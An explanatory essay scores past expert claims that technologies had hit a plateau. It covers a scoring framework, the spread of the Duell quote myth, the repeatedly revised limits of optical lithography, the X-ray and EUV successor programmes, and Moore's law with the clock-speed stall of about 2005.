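# How reliably past claims of technological plateau predicted actual stagnation

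## What a plateau claim is and how to score one

From 1977 on, semiconductor engineers predicted that optical lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, could not make features smaller than about 1.4 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). In 1994, Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* reported that production machines were drawing lines well under one micron and that experts had lowered their limit to about 0.2 microns.

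A plateau claim is a dated statement by an identifiable expert or body that a technology has stopped improving or soon will. The sections below compare plateau claims from nine fields, from chip-making to deep learning, with what later happened to the quantity each claim concerned. They also cover stalls that nobody predicted, and end with AI, where researchers disagree about whether larger models will keep getting better.

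### The S-curve

Most plateau claims rest on the S-curve, a growth curve that rises slowly, then fast, then flattens towards a ceiling. For example, a quantity with a ceiling of 100, measured at equal intervals, might read 4, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 96. The gains between readings are 6, 15, 25, 25, 15 and 6. These numbers follow the logistic curve, the standard S-curve, in which the ratio of growth so far to growth remaining is multiplied by the same factor at every step. Here the factor is three, so the ratio goes from 10/90 to 25/75 to 50/50.

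A forecaster who has only the early readings of 4, 10 and 25 sees growth of roughly two and a half times per step, but a curve on its way to 1,000 would start with almost the same three numbers. The ceiling becomes visible in the data only once growth has begun to slow. The mathematics of fitting such curves is covered later, with life expectancy and oil.

*Technology Dynamics* (Murray, 2008), a lecture for management students at MIT, gives the real case of making phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical used in paint thickeners and soft plastics, from naphthalene. Between 1940 and 1958, scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and other firms spent about 100 working years looking for more efficient ways to do this, and performance rose steadily. From 1958 to 1972 they spent another 70 working years with little improvement, and eventually progress stopped.

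The horizontal axis in that example is effort, and plotting against time instead can change the shape of the curve. Murray also shows Clayton Christensen's data on disk drives from 1970 to 1989, plotted against both calendar years and engineering effort. Storage density grew at a steady 34% a year, while each unit of effort produced more improvement than the last. Neither plot had yet flattened. The cases here use years because forecasters nearly always date their claims that way, but steady growth over time can hide a rise in the effort each improvement takes, or a fall, as with the disks.

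The best-known argument for expecting a technology to reach a ceiling comes from the consultant Richard Foster's 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. Foster argued that early work on a technology yields little because researchers are still learning what matters. Work yields more once they settle on a design, then less and less as the design approaches a physical limit. Foster reasoned that an engineer can work out a physical limit in advance. His example was the sailing ship, whose speed is capped because sails can turn only so much of the wind's power into motion, however much builders refine the design.

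This argument is stronger than extending a trend line because it doesn't depend on a trend. Naphthalene is a good example. It contains more carbon than the product requires, so a pound of it yields about 1.2 pounds of phthalic anhydride, and better process engineering can't raise that much. A pound of orthoxylene, another raw material, yields 1.4 pounds. Advances in oil refining had made orthoxylene plentiful by the early 1960s, and it then caught up with naphthalene on cost.

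Henderson, who interviewed more than a hundred people in the lithography business, thought Foster's argument was unreliable for forecasting. She objected to the assumptions engineers combined with the physics, not to the physics itself. To calculate a limit from a physical law, an engineer also has to assume things like how good a lens can be or how much error a customer will tolerate. The engineers she studied used the values of their own day and treated them as permanent. She also collected older cases of technologies that improved sharply just as a rival arrived. Gas lighting improved so much in response to the electric lamp that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young company, and home iceboxes improved when refrigerators came in.

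Murray also passes on a warning from Christensen that when managers believe a technology is near its limit, they move research money elsewhere and the technology stops improving. This makes plateau claims harder to score, because a claim can come true because people believed it. She teaches the S-curve as a prompt for discussion and tells her students that it is "not a magic forecasting tool".

### Four things a claim may be about

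Much of the disagreement over plateau claims arises because people use the same sentence to talk about different things. A claim may be about a component, which is one part of a larger system, such as the lens in a lithography machine. It may be about a method, which is one way of doing a job, such as making phthalic anhydride from naphthalene. It may also be about a measure, which is the quantity people want to improve by whatever parts or methods, or about a whole field, such as computing.

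Suppose an engineer says in 2010 that "electric vans have gone as far as they will go". (This example and its numbers are invented.) The vans' battery cells store 200 watt-hours per kilogram in both 2010 and 2020. Over that decade, builders lighten the bodies and fit better motors, and the distance a van covers on one charge rises from 150 kilometres to 240. The engineer's claim was true if it was about the cell, which is a component, but false if it was about range, which is a measure.

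Now suppose the battery vans never exceed a range of 240 kilometres, while a competitor replaces the battery with a hydrogen fuel cell and reaches 500. The method, battery power, has plateaued even though the measure, range, has not. The fuel cell is a successor technology, a different method that takes over when an older one slows.

If the engineer meant electric transport as a field, nobody can say whether the sentence was true until somebody picks a measure. This makes claims about whole fields the hardest to check, although they are also the easiest to make. The measure could be range, the cost of delivering a parcel or the number of vans on the road, and these may not move together.

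### The scoring rule

The record for each claim should list who made it, when, which measure it concerned, and what ceiling it set. When progress means a smaller number, as with feature size or price, the limit is a floor, and the same rule applies in the opposite direction. Some claimants gave no figure and said only that improvement was over, so the test for their claims is whether the measure kept improving.

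Each claim is then scored twice, after five years and after twenty. If twenty years have not yet passed, the second score uses the evidence to date. Two scores are needed because a forecaster may be right about the ceiling but badly wrong about the timing, or may describe the next few years accurately but miss a successor technology that arrives in year twelve. A claim that was right at five years and wrong at twenty could still be useful to someone deciding whether to build a factory.

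| Verdict | When it applies | In the van example |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The measure stopped at or short of the ceiling | Range is still about 150 km |
| Held for the component only | The part or method that the claimant pointed to stalled, but the measure kept improving by other means | The cell is unchanged, yet range has reached 240 km |
| Failed | The measure passed the ceiling, and no part or method that the claimant pointed to had stalled | Cell and range have both improved |
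| Open | Too little time has passed, or the evidence does not settle it | The engineer spoke last year |

A failed claim is a false alarm. "Held for the component only" applies when a claimant was right about the engineering but wrong about its consequence. A chemist who announced in 1958 that the naphthalene process had little left to give would have received this verdict, because orthoxylene still offered more product per pound of raw material. Counting such claims as failures would be unfair to the people who made them, and counting them as successes would mislead anyone who cares about the measure.

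The rule does not solve Christensen's problem. If a measure stalls after funders withdraw their research money, the claim scores "held", even though the technology may have been far from its limit. The case histories sometimes show whether the limit or the loss of funding caused the stall.

The count also includes missed plateaus, which are real stalls that experts did not predict, because counting false plateau claims does not show how many stalls went unpredicted. Confident forecasts of continued progress fail too. According to ANZ Bluenotes (2017), an Australian bank's online magazine, a speaker told a space conference in 1985 that tourists would be flying into lunar orbit by 2015, but none did.

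### Why lists of bad predictions are no evidence

Anyone who looks up failed predictions will find dozens of lists, and it is tempting to conclude from them that experts who announce limits are nearly always wrong. The lists cannot support that. Suppose experts make 100 plateau claims and 40 turn out false. An editor who collects howlers prints some of the 40. Suppose instead that they make 1,000 claims and the same 40 are false. The editor prints the same list, although the failure rate has dropped from 40% to 4%. The claims that came true are missing because they make dull reading, and without them there is no rate to compute. (Counts over many technologies, which do supply a rate, come near the end.)

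Scholars feel the same pull, though less strongly. Henderson wrote about lithography because its old age was "unexpectedly long", as her subtitle puts it, and a technology that had become obsolete when expected would have been less interesting to study. The nine fields here are therefore not a random sample either.

Scoring a plateau claim also requires checking whether anyone made it. The most famous one, "Everything that can be invented has been invented", was supposedly said by Charles Duell, the United States commissioner of patents, in 1899. In *A Patently False Patent Myth*, Sass (1989) describes his search for the source. Sass, a retired General Electric librarian, began looking after the TRW Corporation attributed the line to Duell in magazine advertisements in 1985. When he asked the company for its source, the advertising manager referred him to two popular books. One, from 1984,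 cited the other, from 1981, which cited no source and did not name Duell.

In his actual report for 1899, Duell instead described the growth in patents from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899 and asked Congress for help in improving the patent system. According to Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, he said in 1902 that all earlier advances would look "totally insignificant" beside those of the new century.

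The story was in circulation before it was attributed to Duell. In 1843 an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, wrote in his report to Congress that the yearly advance of the arts "seems to presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". He was emphasizing how fast patents were multiplying, and he went on to describe the areas where he expected more of them, so the sentence sounds like a plateau claim only out of context. Eber Jeffery, who investigated the legend in 1940, thought this sentence might be its origin. He found no evidence that any patent official had ever resigned because there was nothing left to invent.

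*Anecdote Origin* (O'Toole, 2023) traces the resignation story to an 1883 issue of *The Electrician*, a New York journal. In that version, an unnamed examiner had quit about forty years earlier, convinced that human inventiveness had reached its limit, and taken up portrait painting. The famous wording appears in *Punch's Almanack* for 1899 as a joke, spoken by an office boy at a publisher's. In clippings collected by Popik, the date of the resignation varies. A children's sermon of 1920 gives 1833, a newspaper column of 1939 gives 1883, and an editorial of 1957 gives 1836. In 1976 a columnist from the US Chamber of Commerce moved the resignation to 1899 and added President McKinley to the story. The *Punch* joke dates from the same year, which may or may not be a coincidence.

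People still repeat the saying despite this. ANZ Bluenotes acknowledges that there is no evidence Duell ever said or believed it, but still uses it to introduce an article on wrong predictions.

The case of John von Neumann, the mathematician whose design underlies most modern computers, is less settled. TechRadar's *7 tech predictions that were way off the mark* attributes to him a 1949 remark that people seemed to have "reached the limits of what it's possible to achieve" with computers. The remark goes on to urge care with such statements, because "they tend to sound pretty silly in five years". TechRadar quotes this warning but still counts the remark as a failed prediction, even though the speaker, whoever it was, doubted the claim while making it.

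It gives no source. The remark also circulates on Server Fault, a question-and-answer site for system administrators, with the date "circa 1949" but no source. The remark does not appear in Today in Science History's *John von Neumann Quotes*, which gives sources for most of its entries and flags one it could not trace. None of this proves it false, since von Neumann may have said it in conversation.

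In December 1949 von Neumann certainly published a one-page paper on the future of high-speed computing, which Ptak (2011) reprints in *History of the Future*. In it he rejected a worry common at the time, that very fast machines would outrun the people planning and coding their work and so run out of things to do. He argued that people had always chosen problems to suit the speed of their machines, and that they would choose larger problems for faster machines after perhaps a year or two of inefficient use. His examples included turbulence, shock waves and the quantum mechanics of several particles. He also wrote of the "extremely high speeds which may now be hoped for", which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the technology had reached its limit.

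Neither saying can be scored under the rule above. The one attributed to Duell has no known speaker, the one attributed to von Neumann has no known source document, and neither includes a measure that anyone could check.

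## Optical lithography: limits predicted from 1977 on

Forecasts about optical lithography are easier to check than the sayings attributed to Duell and von Neumann, because the forecasters named a measure, the width of the narrowest line a machine can print, and most of them predicted a figure for it.

Chipmakers coat a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, with a resist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine then projects light onto the resist through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the circuit. A developer strips away the exposed resist, and the remaining resist shields the silicon under it while other machines etch the surface or deposit metal. Chipmakers repeat this for every layer, as many as twenty times in the early 1990s, and each layer has to line up with the ones below. Narrower lines make circuits faster and cooler. According to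 Henderson, a machine of the late 1960s cost a few thousand dollars and printed lines 10 to 15 microns wide, while a 1994 machine cost two to three million dollars.

### The two formulas

Light spreads out as it passes the edges of a pattern, which blurs the image. The narrowest line a machine can focus is:

resolution = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, so larger lenses have higher numerical apertures. The factor k1 covers nearly everything else, including the quality of the resist and how tightly the factory controls its process. A smaller result means finer lines.

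A second formula gives the depth of focus, which is how far the wafer's surface can sit above or below the ideal plane before the image blurs:

depth of focus = k2 × wavelength ÷ (numerical aperture)²

Here k2 is about 0.5. Halving the wavelength halves both the line width and the depth of focus. Doubling the aperture also halves the line width, but it cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. Engineers in the late 1970s therefore saw shorter wavelengths as the only practical way to print narrower lines.

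### Where the 1.44-micron limit came from

Henderson reconstructed the forecast of 1977 from these formulas. Engineers took k1 to be 1.0 and the largest usable aperture to be 0.167. Their lamps emitted light at 436 nanometres (0.436 microns), and 0.436 ÷ 0.167 gives lines of about 2.6 microns. They doubted that they could use light much shorter than 240 nanometres, and 0.240 ÷ 0.167 gives 1.44 microns, which they took as the limit. (Henderson calls the 240-nanometre light the "i-line", but that is a slip. The i-line of a mercury lamp is at 365 nanometres, which would give 2.2 microns.)

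The figure of 0.167 had two origins. The dominant machines between 1974 and 1980 focused light with mirrors, and engineers found it very hard to build that design with a higher aperture. Chipmakers also wanted a depth of focus three times the line width. If we set the formula for depth of focus equal to three times the formula for line width, the wavelength cancels out and the aperture is k2 ÷ (3 × k1), or 0.5 ÷ 3 = 0.167. A machine with a higher aperture could draw finer lines, but the factory couldn't reliably keep them in focus.

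The table applies Henderson's later values one after another, keeping the wavelength at 240 nanometres throughout.

| Change | k1 | Aperture | Depth of focus (microns) | Narrowest line (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-1970s assumptions | 1.0 | 0.167 | 4.3 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Tighter focus control, allowing larger lenses still | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
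| Better resists and process control, in factories | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| The same, in laboratories | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The lenses improved because the design of the machine changed. Manufacturers introduced machines with glass lenses in 1978, and by 1980 it was clear that chipmakers would buy them. Nikon and Canon soon entered the business and made advances in lens design that Western rivals took years to match. Larger lenses alone would have helped little, because they reduced the depth of focus to less than a sixth of what it had been. Chipmakers had to learn to work with a depth of focus about equal to the line width. Some laboratories then pushed k1 below 0.5, which lowered the supposed limit to about 0.2 microns.

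Henderson had unusually full records for this history. She collected the research costs and sales of every product development project from 1962, when work on the first commercial machine began, to 1986. She did her interviews in 1987 and 1988, then sent her written histories back to participants for correction. She concluded that engineers had mistaken current performance for a physical limit because, after years of refining one design, nobody questioned its working values. For example, they treated a k1 of 1.0 as a limit when it was only what factories achieved at the time.

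The arithmetic strongly supports this explanation, because changing those values is enough to remove the limit. Her account of what the engineers were thinking is less certain, since she interviewed them about ten years later, when the forecast's outcome was known. She also attributes the forecast to unnamed "industry experts", and other accounts give different numbers. Hardin's *Lasers in lithography* gives the 1970s belief as 1.25 microns, and *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X-Ray Lithography* (Physics Today, October 1991) gives about 1 micron. The 1977 claim is best read as a general view in the industry.

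### New limits, 1986 to 2002

Later forecasters can be identified, and the limits they predicted kept changing. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, published *Microelectronics Research and Development* in March 1986. The experts it consulted expected miniaturization to level off in about fifteen years, with the smallest dimensions between 0.1 and 0.2 microns. Maynard (1988), a Defense Department director, told Congress in *Statement on the X-Ray Lithography Program* that optical methods would reach their practical limit at about 0.35 microns in the early 1990s.

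*Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation* (Webre, 1990), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, reported that by July 1990 the consensus limit for optical lithography was 0.25 to 0.3 microns. Webre advised some scepticism, because many analysts in the early 1980s had thought light would be useless below one micron. He reported that opinion was divided, but that most American chipmakers and their research consortium, Sematech, believed they could stretch optical lithography past the year 2000. These firms, which would have had to pay for a replacement, turned out to be right. A 1991 forecast reprinted in Optics & Photonics News' *Looking Back* put the limit at 0.3 microns, "perhaps slightly below".

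Physics Today put the diffraction limit of the newest light sources at about 0.4 microns. The resolution formula gives that figure for 248-nanometre light if k1 is 0.8 and the aperture is 0.5, the factory values Henderson reports for about that time. Her explanation therefore seems to fit both this limit and the one from 1977.

The same article described a way around it, the phase-shifting mask, which varies in thickness so that some of the light waves arrive out of step and cancel light that has spread into places that should stay dark. Marc Levenson and colleagues at IBM had proposed this in 1980, but it had received little attention. By 1991 two Japanese firms had used it to make very simple devices with features of 0.17 to 0.18 microns. According to Physics Today, such innovations might take optical lithography below 0.25 microns, but chips holding 256 megabits or more would probably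 need X-rays.

In 1994 experts had settled on 0.2 microns as the limit, and Henderson calculated in her own paper that, at the current rate of progress, makers of the most advanced chips would replace optical lithography within three or four years. The following year Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder known for Moore's law of ever denser chips, told a lithography conference that he saw no way for conventional optics to go beyond 0.18 microns (Moore 1995, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*). He admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level", but he thought this time was different because almost every material absorbs light of the wavelength required.

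Derbyshire (June 1998) wrote in *Deciphering Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that the era of optical lithography was ending. Her reason was partly economic. Engineers could print lines much narrower than the wavelength, but with less and less margin for error. Levinson (January 2002), chairman of the US lithography group for the industry's official roadmap, wrote in *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap* that physical limits were close. Levinson said chipmakers would need a successor for the 45-nanometre generation unless some invention significantly changed how they practised optical lithography.

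By then, lithographers joked that the death of their technology was always seven years away. *FAB Expectations*, a 2008 article from the international optics society SPIE, repeats the joke and cites a 1997 handbook chapter that Levinson co-wrote.

### From 193-nanometre light to 37-nanometre lines

The invention Levinson had allowed for was immersion, which fills the gap between the lens and the wafer with water. Microscope users had long used immersion. A lens working through air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1. Water raises that limit, and Goossens's *The amazing longevity of Moore's Law* gives 1.35 as the highest aperture that immersion machines reached.

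Immersion replaced a planned move to lasers at 157 nanometres. In December 2002 the journalist Hogan reported that Sematech's director of lithography, Tony Yen, expected these lasers to define the state of the art by the end of 2005. Oxygen and water vapour absorb light at that wavelength, so the machines would have needed purging to a few parts per million. They would also have needed new glass for masks and new resists. Goossens's list of the wavelengths that drove each generation goes directly from 193 nanometres to 13.5. Moore was right that materials would block the route to shorter wavelengths, but this happened later than he expected.

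By October 2008, SPIE reported, immersion machines could print lines as narrow as 37 nanometres. At a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, that corresponds to a k1 of 0.26 in the resolution formula. This time the limit was physical, because diffraction prevents k1 from falling below 0.25 when a machine prints evenly spaced lines in a single exposure. Levinson's warning was sound for the same reason. A 193-nanometre machine working in air cannot do better than about 48 nanometres, so it could not have printed 45-nanometre lines in one exposure.

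Chipmakers got past the floor with double patterning, which splits a dense layer between two masks, each with lines far enough apart to print, and exposes one set of lines between the other. In 2002, the electrical engineer Eli Yablonovitch had argued to Hogan that this would work because the formula limits how closely lines can be packed but not how thin a single line can be. At MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Mike Fritze had already used 248-nanometre light to print an isolated line 9 nanometres wide. Yen objected that extra masks are expensive and extra exposures slow the factory down. He was right about the cost, but chipmakers paid it. A conference talk reported by SemiWiki put optical technology at "pretty much" 14 nanometres.

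The narrowest line shrank by a factor of 39, from 1.44 microns in the old forecast to 37 nanometres in 2008. Larger apertures account for a factor of 8.1 and lower k1 for 3.9. Shorter wavelengths, which engineers in 1977 had considered the only practical way to narrow the line, account for a factor of 1.2.

### The bet on X-rays

The same forecasters expected a successor technology within a few years, and X-ray lithography was the favourite. X-rays have a wavelength of around one nanometre, so the blurring that limits optical machines hardly affects them. *X-Ray Lithography For Integrated Circuits* (McCoy, August 1977) judged the available masks, resists and X-ray sources good enough to make chips with features of 1 to 5 microns.

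Ordinary lenses do not focus X-rays, so X-ray machines printed the shadow of a mask held a few tens of microns or less above the wafer. The pattern on the mask had to be exactly the size of the circuit, and mask-makers had to draw it on a thin, fragile membrane. Optical machines shrink the image, typically by a factor of five, so their masks can be drawn that much larger.

The strongest source of X-rays was a synchrotron, a ring in which magnets bend the path of fast electrons and make them radiate. Webre estimated that a ring would cost $20 million to $25 million and supply sixteen printing machines costing $2 million each. With the other equipment and the building, the total came to between $75 million and $85 million. If the ring broke down, the whole factory would soon stop.

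Governments and companies paid for rings anyway. Physics Today reported that IBM had spent about $100 million on its X-ray facility in New York State, and Henderson put the company's total investment in X-ray lithography at over a billion dollars. Thirteen Japanese companies formed a consortium with a budget of $100 million, including $70 million from their government. A German ring had stopped running because its magnets never worked properly.

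IBM's ring worked. Lesoine and Leavey (1998), in *IBM advanced lithography facility*, reported that it was available about 99% of the time and that they had printed features of 70 nanometres. They called X-ray lithography "the most likely successor" to optical. They ran the facility, so they were not neutral, but the technical results were real. However, optical lithography had also improved. The designers of the first X-ray machines had aimed for 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 a machine had to come close to 0.1 microns to be worth buying.

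According to Bits&Chips' *The prehistory of EUV*, science and industry gave up on the method for commercial chips around the turn of the century. The speaker in SemiWiki's report blamed the need for a synchrotron and full-size masks, but mainly the false assumption that optical methods could not go below 0.25 microns. In 2005 the engineer Pease concluded from the X-ray and electron-beam programmes that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to displace it.

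Christensen warned that a limit can come true because people believe in it. Belief in the optical limit did send a great deal of money into these programmes, but optical lithography kept improving, partly because, as Physics Today noted, manufacturers wanted to keep using the equipment they had already bought.

### Extreme ultraviolet arrives late

The technology that did follow began as a branch of X-ray research. In 1991 physicists at Bell Labs and Sandia were projecting small images using mirrors and light with a wavelength of about 13 nanometres, a method they called X-ray projection. In SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, the Bell Labs researcher Obert Wood says the name changed around 1993, when his manager Rick Freeman suggested "extreme ultraviolet" because it sounded like deep ultraviolet, which chipmakers already used.

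Glass and air both absorb light at this wavelength, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror consists of many thin layers and, in 1991, reflected at best about 65% of the light. After six mirrors, only about 8% would remain, so engineers worried for a long time about the brightness of the source. In 2008, SPIE still said the big question was whether machines could deliver enough light to process a hundred wafers an hour.

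Intel backed extreme ultraviolet in 2000 (Diefendorff, *Extreme Lithography*, 2000). In 2002 Sematech was aiming for first use in 2007, though Yen told Hogan that it might slip to 2008 or 2009. EE Journal (April 2014) noted that it was "still not here" and that some writers wondered whether it ever would be. *EUV Lithography* (Naulleau, 2019) reports that high-volume production began in 2019, after 35 years of development. The 2002 forecast of five to seven years was therefore at least ten years too short. Forecasters had been too pessimistic about the old technology and too optimistic about both candidates to replace it.

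The first production machines had a numerical aperture of 0.33, and chipmakers are now moving to 0.55. Tom's Hardware's *Beyond EUV chipmaking tech pushes soft X-ray lithography closer to challenging Hyper-NA* reports that the new machines have a resolution of 8 nanometres without multiple patterning. At the same k1, the older machines would have a resolution of about 13 nanometres.

### Scoring the claims

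Whether optical lithography ever ended depends on whether extreme ultraviolet lithography counts as optical. Goossens, who works for the machine-maker ASML, treats it as the latest step in a fifty-year series governed by the same resolution formula. It still projects an image of a mask onto a resist. But Hogan found people in 2002 who thought it closer to X-ray lithography than to optical. Its light source, mirrors, vacuum and masks were all new. Physics doesn't settle the question, since "soft X-ray" and "extreme ultraviolet" are loose names for roughly the same range of wavelengths.

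It is fairest to use terms as each claimant used them. Derbyshire and Levinson both listed extreme ultraviolet as a candidate to succeed optical lithography, so it counts as a successor for their claims. In the table, "open" after five years means production had not yet clearly passed the limit.

| Claim | Limit | After five years | After twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry view, 1977 | 1.44 microns | Open | Failed |
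| Office of Technology Assessment, 1986 | 0.1–0.2 microns, for chips generally | Open | Failed |
| Maynard, 1988 | 0.35 microns | Open | Failed |
| Webre, 1990 | 0.25–0.3 microns | Open | Failed |
| Optics & Photonics News, 1991 | 0.3 microns or slightly below | Open | Failed |
| Physics Today, 1991 | Somewhat below 0.25 microns | Open | Failed |
| Henderson, 1994 | 0.2 microns, replacement in three to four years | Failed | Failed |
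| Moore, 1995 | 0.18 microns | Open | Failed |
| Derbyshire, 1998 | None given | Failed | Failed |
| Levinson, 2002 | 45-nanometre generation, without an invention | Open | Held for the component only |

Whether extreme ultraviolet counts as optical lithography affects only the verdict in the last row, on Levinson's claim. Immersion machines had printed 37-nanometre lines without extreme ultraviolet, which refutes every earlier figure. Derbyshire's claim fails even if extreme ultraviolet is a successor, because her twenty years ended in 2018, a year before it entered volume production. Levinson's claim holds up better in that case, because ultraviolet light and glass lenses did reach a physical limit, after the kind of invention he had allowed for, and chipmakers then turned to one of the two successors he had named. If extreme ultraviolet is a form of optical lithography, that successor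 never came and his claim failed too.

Nine of the ten claims failed, but this is weaker evidence against such claims than it looks because they were not independent. The forecasters read the same journals and attended the same conferences, and several were repeating a shared consensus. They also do better in the five-year column. Most set their limit a few generations ahead, so a factory manager planning the next machine would have lost nothing by believing them. The losses fell on the X-ray programmes, which could pay off only if the limit was real.

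The question came up most recently in early 2026, at the fiftieth anniversary of the industry's main lithography conference. Hutcheson (2026), in *Are there no more wavelengths?*, reported that people there were asking whether 13.5 nanometres would be the last wavelength, given the cost and technical difficulty of developing anything shorter. Researchers are already experimenting with light of about 6.7 nanometres. Hutcheson had been sceptical of such work before the conference, but wrote afterwards that he was now "not so sure" about it.

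## Computer chips: Moore's law and the clock-speed stall

Because optical lithography outlasted its predicted limits, chipmakers could keep shrinking transistors, the electrical switches that make up a processor. Until about 2005, smaller transistors also made processors run faster. Then clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, almost stopped rising, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Claims in those years that Moore's law had ended were therefore right about clock speed but wrong about transistor counts.

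### What Moore predicted

Moore's law began as an observation about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that adding components to a chip at first makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and package. Beyond a certain number, the cost per component rises again because too many chips are defective. In 1965, the number with the lowest cost per component was about 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975. He thought that so many components would not overheat, because a flat chip has plenty of surface for cooling and a smaller circuit can run faster on the same power per unit area.

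The number of components per chip doubled about every year from 1959 to 1975, growing about 65,000-fold. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided this growth into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had packed components 32 times more densely, which together explained a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness" in circuit and device design, such as using up empty space between components. The newest memory chips had almost no empty space left, so he expected at most another factor of four from cleverness. He predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

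This claim that one source of progress would plateau was correct, and the slowdown came early. Moore explained in 1995 that he had allowed five more years of annual doubling because he knew Intel was developing two denser memory chips. Radiation from the packaging material made the chips lose data, so Intel never sold them as memory, and the growth rate dropped immediately.

### Dennard scaling

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out the rules for shrinking a transistor without making the chip hotter. The engineer has to reduce the voltages by the same factor as the dimensions. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) explains the result with this formula:

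power per unit area = gates per unit area × capacitance per gate × clock speed × voltage²

A gate is a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation, and its capacitance determines how much charge it takes to switch. Chipmakers typically shrank dimensions by a factor of 1.4 per generation. This doubled the number of gates in a given area, divided the capacitance of each by 1.4, let the clock run 1.4 times faster and halved the square of the voltage. The effects on heat cancelled out, so customers got twice as many gates running 40% faster with no more heat from each square millimetre.

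Clock speeds rose faster than this. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) reported a 50-fold increase during the 1990s, with manufacturing contributing a factor of about 13 and design a factor of 4. Designers had split each instruction into more and shorter steps so that the clock could tick more often, but this made chips produce more heat. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues) found that power per unit area had risen 30-fold, mainly because of such design changes.

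### How leakage ended it

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold, but a little current leaks through even when it is off. Dennard's rules require the threshold to shrink along with everything else. Leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size.

Figures from Horowitz and colleagues imply that leakage increases about tenfold for every 80 millivolts cut from a transistor's threshold voltage. If the threshold starts at 400 millivolts, dividing it by 1.4 in one generation lowers it to 286 millivolts and multiplies the leakage by about 27. Another generation lowers it to 204 millivolts and multiplies the leakage by about ten again. At some point the chip wastes more power through leakage than it saves through lower voltage, so designers stopped lowering the threshold. They then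 had to stop lowering the supply voltage too, because a transistor switches slowly when its supply is close to its threshold. Horowitz and colleagues found that supply voltage fell in step with feature size until the 130-nanometre generation, and slowly or not at all after that.

If voltage stays constant, power per unit area doubles with each chip generation. If clock speed also stays constant, power per unit area still rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation.

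Designers therefore used their extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Gelsinger had recommended this in 2001, citing a rule of thumb from his Intel colleague Fred Pollack that a processor with twice the area performs only about 1.4 times better. Two cores can do twice the work of one, but only if programmers can divide the work between them.

Current also leaked through the insulating layer beneath the control terminal. In experimental transistors that Intel announced in June 2001, this layer was three atoms thick, thin enough for electrons to tunnel through (Intel, 2001). Intel introduced a different insulator in 2007, which let transistors keep shrinking but didn't make voltages start falling again.

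Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* reports that clock speeds doubled nearly every 18 months from the late 1980s to 2002. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz (billion steps per second) in 2004. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip could reach 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, only 1.6 times as fast. The Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020) dates the clock-speed plateau to 2005.

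### Who warned, and who promised 20 gigahertz

The cause was known from the start, as Dennard and colleagues wrote in 1974 that leakage would not scale. The forum post *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* also describes a 1995 paper, co-written by Dennard, which concluded that leakage would not be much of a problem until 2004. That was very nearly right, although 2004 was also the last year the paper's guidelines covered.

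Clock speeds had flattened once before, in the mid-1980s. Chipmakers raised them again by switching to CMOS circuits, which used about a tenth of the power. Jan Rabaey's textbook on digital circuits, which the forum post quotes, warned in its 1995 edition that power was becoming a problem again and that "there does not seem to be a new technology around the corner". The 2003 edition repeated the sentence.

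Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, presented a well-known graph of rising power density in 1999. In February 2001, Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, warned that unless designs changed, chips would be as hot as a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and as hot as the sun's surface five years later (The Register, *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips*, 2001). He wrote in the accompanying paper that "business as usual" would not work.

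The same paper ends with a prediction that processors would run at 20 to 30 gigahertz in 2010. One likely reason for the high figure is that an earlier forecast of Gelsinger's had been too low. He described both forecasts as bold, but the earlier one, made with colleagues in 1989, put clock speed in 2000 at just over 250 megahertz, and Intel's fastest chip that year ran about six times faster.

In June 2001 Intel also said it would build processors with a billion transistors running at close to 20 gigahertz in about 2007. According to Intel's timeline, its new four-core chip of 2007 had 820 million transistors, 18% fewer than forecast, and a clock speed just above 3 gigahertz, about a sixth of the forecast speed. In 2002 Gelsinger lowered his figure for 2010 to 15 gigahertz, according to a PC World report quoted in the forum thread *How is your 15 GHz Pentium 5 doing*. That year, according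 to DVHardware, Intel's president, Paul Otellini, said the company's next processor would reach 5 gigahertz and the one after it 6, but neither reached its predicted speed.

The industry's official roadmap contained the same mistake. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) lists its projected clock speeds as 5.2 gigahertz for 2005, 11.5 for 2010 and 28.8 for 2016. Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, also wrote in these slides that the "speed knob" and the "power knob" were running out and that clock speed could no longer double with each generation. The group had lowered its forecast growth rate, but the forecasts were still far too high.

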